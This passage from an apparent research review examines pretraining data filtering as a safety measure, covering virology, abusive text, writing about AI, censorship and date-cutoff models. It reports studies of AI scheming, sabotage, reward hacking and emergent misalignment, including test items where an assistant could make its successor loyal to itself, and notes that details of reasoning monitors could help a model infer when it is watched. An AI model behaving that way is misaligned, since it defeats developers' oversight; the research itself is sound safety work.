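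A model that can write both politely and rudely needs about one bit of information to tell it which to do, and a few examples in a prompt easily supply that. Picking one viral strain out of a thousand takes about ten bits, and a laboratory protocol involves many such choices. Examples of other biology questions don't supply the information needed to make them.

Rathi and Radford make the related point that medical words a model never trained on are much easier to recognise than toxicity. Abuse consists largely of familiar words arranged in a hostile way, so a model that has read little abuse has no comparable signal for recognising it.

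O'Brien and colleagues present their explanation as speculation. It would count against their explanation if a filtered model stayed civil through thousands of steps of training on abuse, or if one recovered specialist facts from a few examples that didn't contain them. The existing comparison sets biology models of 6.9 billion parameters, without instruction training, against instruction-trained models a quarter of that size. A fairer test would filter the same training text separately for each target, train models of one size, and measure how much text each needed to recover what was filtered out.

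The distinction may also be too coarse. Rust is precise knowledge, but the model trained without it still caught up quickly. The success of filtering seems to depend both on whether a subject consists of facts and on how much of it the model can infer from the rest of the training text.

### Writing about AI

The web text used to train models includes science fiction about murderous computers, news reports of chatbots misbehaving, and technical papers on how an AI system might deceive the people testing it. Chen and colleagues suggested, at the end of their account of Anthropic's weapons filter, that developers remove some of this. Developers could remove research papers that describe effective strategies for misbehaviour, such as sabotage, scheming (secretly working towards other aims) and reward hacking (scoring well on a task without doing what its designers wanted). A model trained on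 such a paper might use a strategy from it much later, even if the prompt didn't mention the paper. Developers could also remove documents that encourage such behaviour. Chen and colleagues hoped that removing both would make models less capable of misbehaving and less inclined to do it, but they did not test the idea.

The proposal tries both to remove knowledge of strategy and to reduce a model's inclination to scheme. Papers on strategy resemble virology papers in that they have known authors and places of publication, and some contain details a model might not work out alone. For example, a detailed account of how developers monitor a model's written reasoning could help the model infer when somebody is watching. Inclination is harder to filter, because any story about a scheming robot might contribute to it.

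Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested the effect on inclination. Kyle O'Brien is one of the authors, and their unfiltered model starts from the unfiltered *Deep Ignorance* model. They trained three more models of the same size, 6.9 billion parameters, and changed only the text about AI:

- For the filtered model, a blocklist removed general discussion of AI and negative portrayals of intelligent non-human characters, such as the computer HAL 9000. It flagged 9.3% of the pretraining data, and the researchers filled the gap with other text.
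- For the "misalignment" model, they left the original text in place and added artificial documents, about 1% of the total, in which AI systems act against their developers' wishes.
- For the "alignment" model, they added the same amount of text in which AI systems face similar choices and act well.

The test consisted of 4,174 questions, each of which put an AI assistant in a difficult situation and offered two actions. In one question, the assistant is designing its own successor and can make it loyal either to the developers or to the assistant. The researchers wrote artificial documents, including news articles, research papers, lecture transcripts and film plots, to match the 2,671 questions drawn from articles. They wrote none for the other 1,503, which were drawn from textbooks and served as a check. The table gives the share of bad choices, and guessing would produce 50%.

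| Model | Article questions | Textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% |
| Filtered | 31% | 22% |
| Misalignment text added | 51% | 40% |
| Alignment text added | 9% | 6% |

Filtering helped by 14 and 18 points. The unfiltered model performed close to chance, while the filtered one clearly leaned towards the better action. The filtered model's training data included very little about how AI systems behave, so it presumably relied on what people write about good conduct in general. If so, the filter worked partly because it didn't remove knowledge of people.

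Adding good examples worked much better than removing bad ones, and doing both worked about as well as adding alone. The training data included more than 2,800 favourable documents per article question on average, so it closely matched that part of the test. The textbook questions had no matching documents, but the score still fell from 40% to 6%. However, Claude Opus 4.5 wrote both sets of questions from AI safety material, so they may be similar in style.

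The researchers then gave all four models the same assistant training, including safety examples. When prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless, the unfiltered model still chose badly 34% of the time, and the model trained on alignment text did so 9% of the time. The model trained on extra misalignment text did better than the unfiltered one, which fits the finding that exposure to abusive text can make abuse easier to train away. Alignment text lowered scores on seven tests of general ability by an average of two to four points, and filtering lowered them by about one point.

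Tice and colleagues suggest that the filtered model did worse because its training data contained very little about AI systems in high-stakes situations. Many of the favourable documents describe a system that considers the harmful option and rejects it. They acknowledge that asking a model to choose between two written actions measures its inclination, and that their models could not have carried out a complicated deception anyway.

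This filter clearly weakened a propensity, which complicates the view that filters cannot remove propensities. The results are less informative about whether such changes last. The researchers also tested emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow kind of harmful example makes it misbehave broadly. Adding good examples in pretraining did not prevent it. A fairly narrow attack may therefore still override a tendency that developers instil in pretraining.

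### Removing a viewpoint

An attitude can be harder to find than abuse, because people express it without special vocabulary. *Position* (Ball and Hackemann, 2026), a paper on how censors could use AI safety methods, points out that keyword lists can readily remove specific facts or historical events. Removing a viewpoint takes a model that judges each document. To keep a language model from learning about a particular protest, a censor can search for its date and place, but criticism of a government may appear in a complaint about a hospital queue or a joke about a mayor.

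Their main real example is China, where companies filter out "problematic" information and build lists of keywords that conflict with official values. The regulator reportedly also requires companies to test a model on 20,000 to 70,000 questions and to prepare 5,000 to 10,000 prompts that it must refuse, about half of them on political ideology and criticism of the Communist Party. The authorities evidently don't rely on filtering alone to control what a model says.

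Ball and Hackemann also cite evidence that Western models censor themselves when users write in Simplified Chinese, because the available text in that script reflects government control. A filter on training text can apparently shape attitudes if it covers most of what people publish in a language. In this case, that required a state to control publishing, and the models' developers did not intend the effect.

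### Models that stop at a date

Another way to limit what a model knows is to train it only on text from before a chosen year. The date serves as a label for filtering, like the species name in a protein database. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (*A Language Model from 1913*, 2026) trained a model of 7.24 billion parameters on 54 billion tokens of English from before 1913. They report reasonable performance on tests of language understanding. They also made a test of 2,344 historical events to check what the model knows and whether its knowledge stops at the cutoff.

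Several other projects have trained models on text from before a cutoff date. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) describes models trained on Polish text from before 1918. It also lists Ranke-4B, a family of models with cutoffs between 1913 and 1946, and ChronoGPT, a series with one model for each year from 1999 to 2024. Researchers use the yearly models to test forecasting methods, since a test isn't fair if the model's training data includes the events it has to predict. *Lüshi-1840* (2026) describes a model of Classical Chinese for research on historical language and on training cutoffs.

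Dates are less reliable than species labels. A Victorian novel may include a modern introduction, and a library may record the year of a reprint. For the Chinese model, the researchers used a language model to sort the books by date, so they still had to classify the books.

These models are all meant to exclude later events, but a 1913 cutoff also removes most of modern psychology. The terms "cognitive dissonance" and "foot-in-the-door", and the experiments behind them, came decades later. The remaining text still includes novels, sermons, advertisements, court reports and private letters. If a model learns about people mainly from ordinary writing, one with a 1913 cutoff should have learned a great deal about jealousy, flattery and fraud, but very little about the research on them.

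To measure how much the psychological literature adds to a model's practical knowledge of people, a researcher could ask the 1913 model and a modern model, trained on the same amount of text, how people feel and act in everyday situations. Tests of historical events don't measure this. The questions would need rewriting to avoid cars and telephones as far as possible. A small gap between the models' scores would be good evidence that the literature adds little. A large gap would be harder to interpret, because manners and language have also changed since 1913.

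### Does a separate literature decide the outcome?

Filters can only partly remove attitudes, harmful behaviour or talk about AI. A topic is easy to find and delete when it has its own literature. 4chan posts come from a single website, and classifiers can recognise abuse well enough to sort hundreds of billions of tokens. But removing abusive text made models easier to push into harmful behaviour in some tests, and gave them little protection against fine-tuning. Writing about AI was also easy enough to find, and removing it improved the models' choices, but adding better examples improved them more.

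Removal lasts only if the missing text also contains something that a model can't get from the rest of its training or from a short prompt. Specialist virology meets this condition better than the other targets, at least in models of the size that researchers have tested. Events after 1913 also meet it, because earlier text can't report them. Abuse and compliance don't, because a few examples are enough to bring them out.

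RMU is probably poorly suited to removing deception. A developer would need a forget set of deceptive text that looked different from honest text, but a fraudulent email saying that an invoice is attached uses the same words as a real one. Because RMU seems to work largely by recognising a subject's vocabulary, the altered model might produce gibberish about legitimate invoices too. Maini and colleagues kept examples of fraud and deception in the training text but rewrote them as requests that an assistant declines. A model trained this way still learns what a fraudulent invoice looks like, and whether it writes one on request depends on how well its refusal training holds up.
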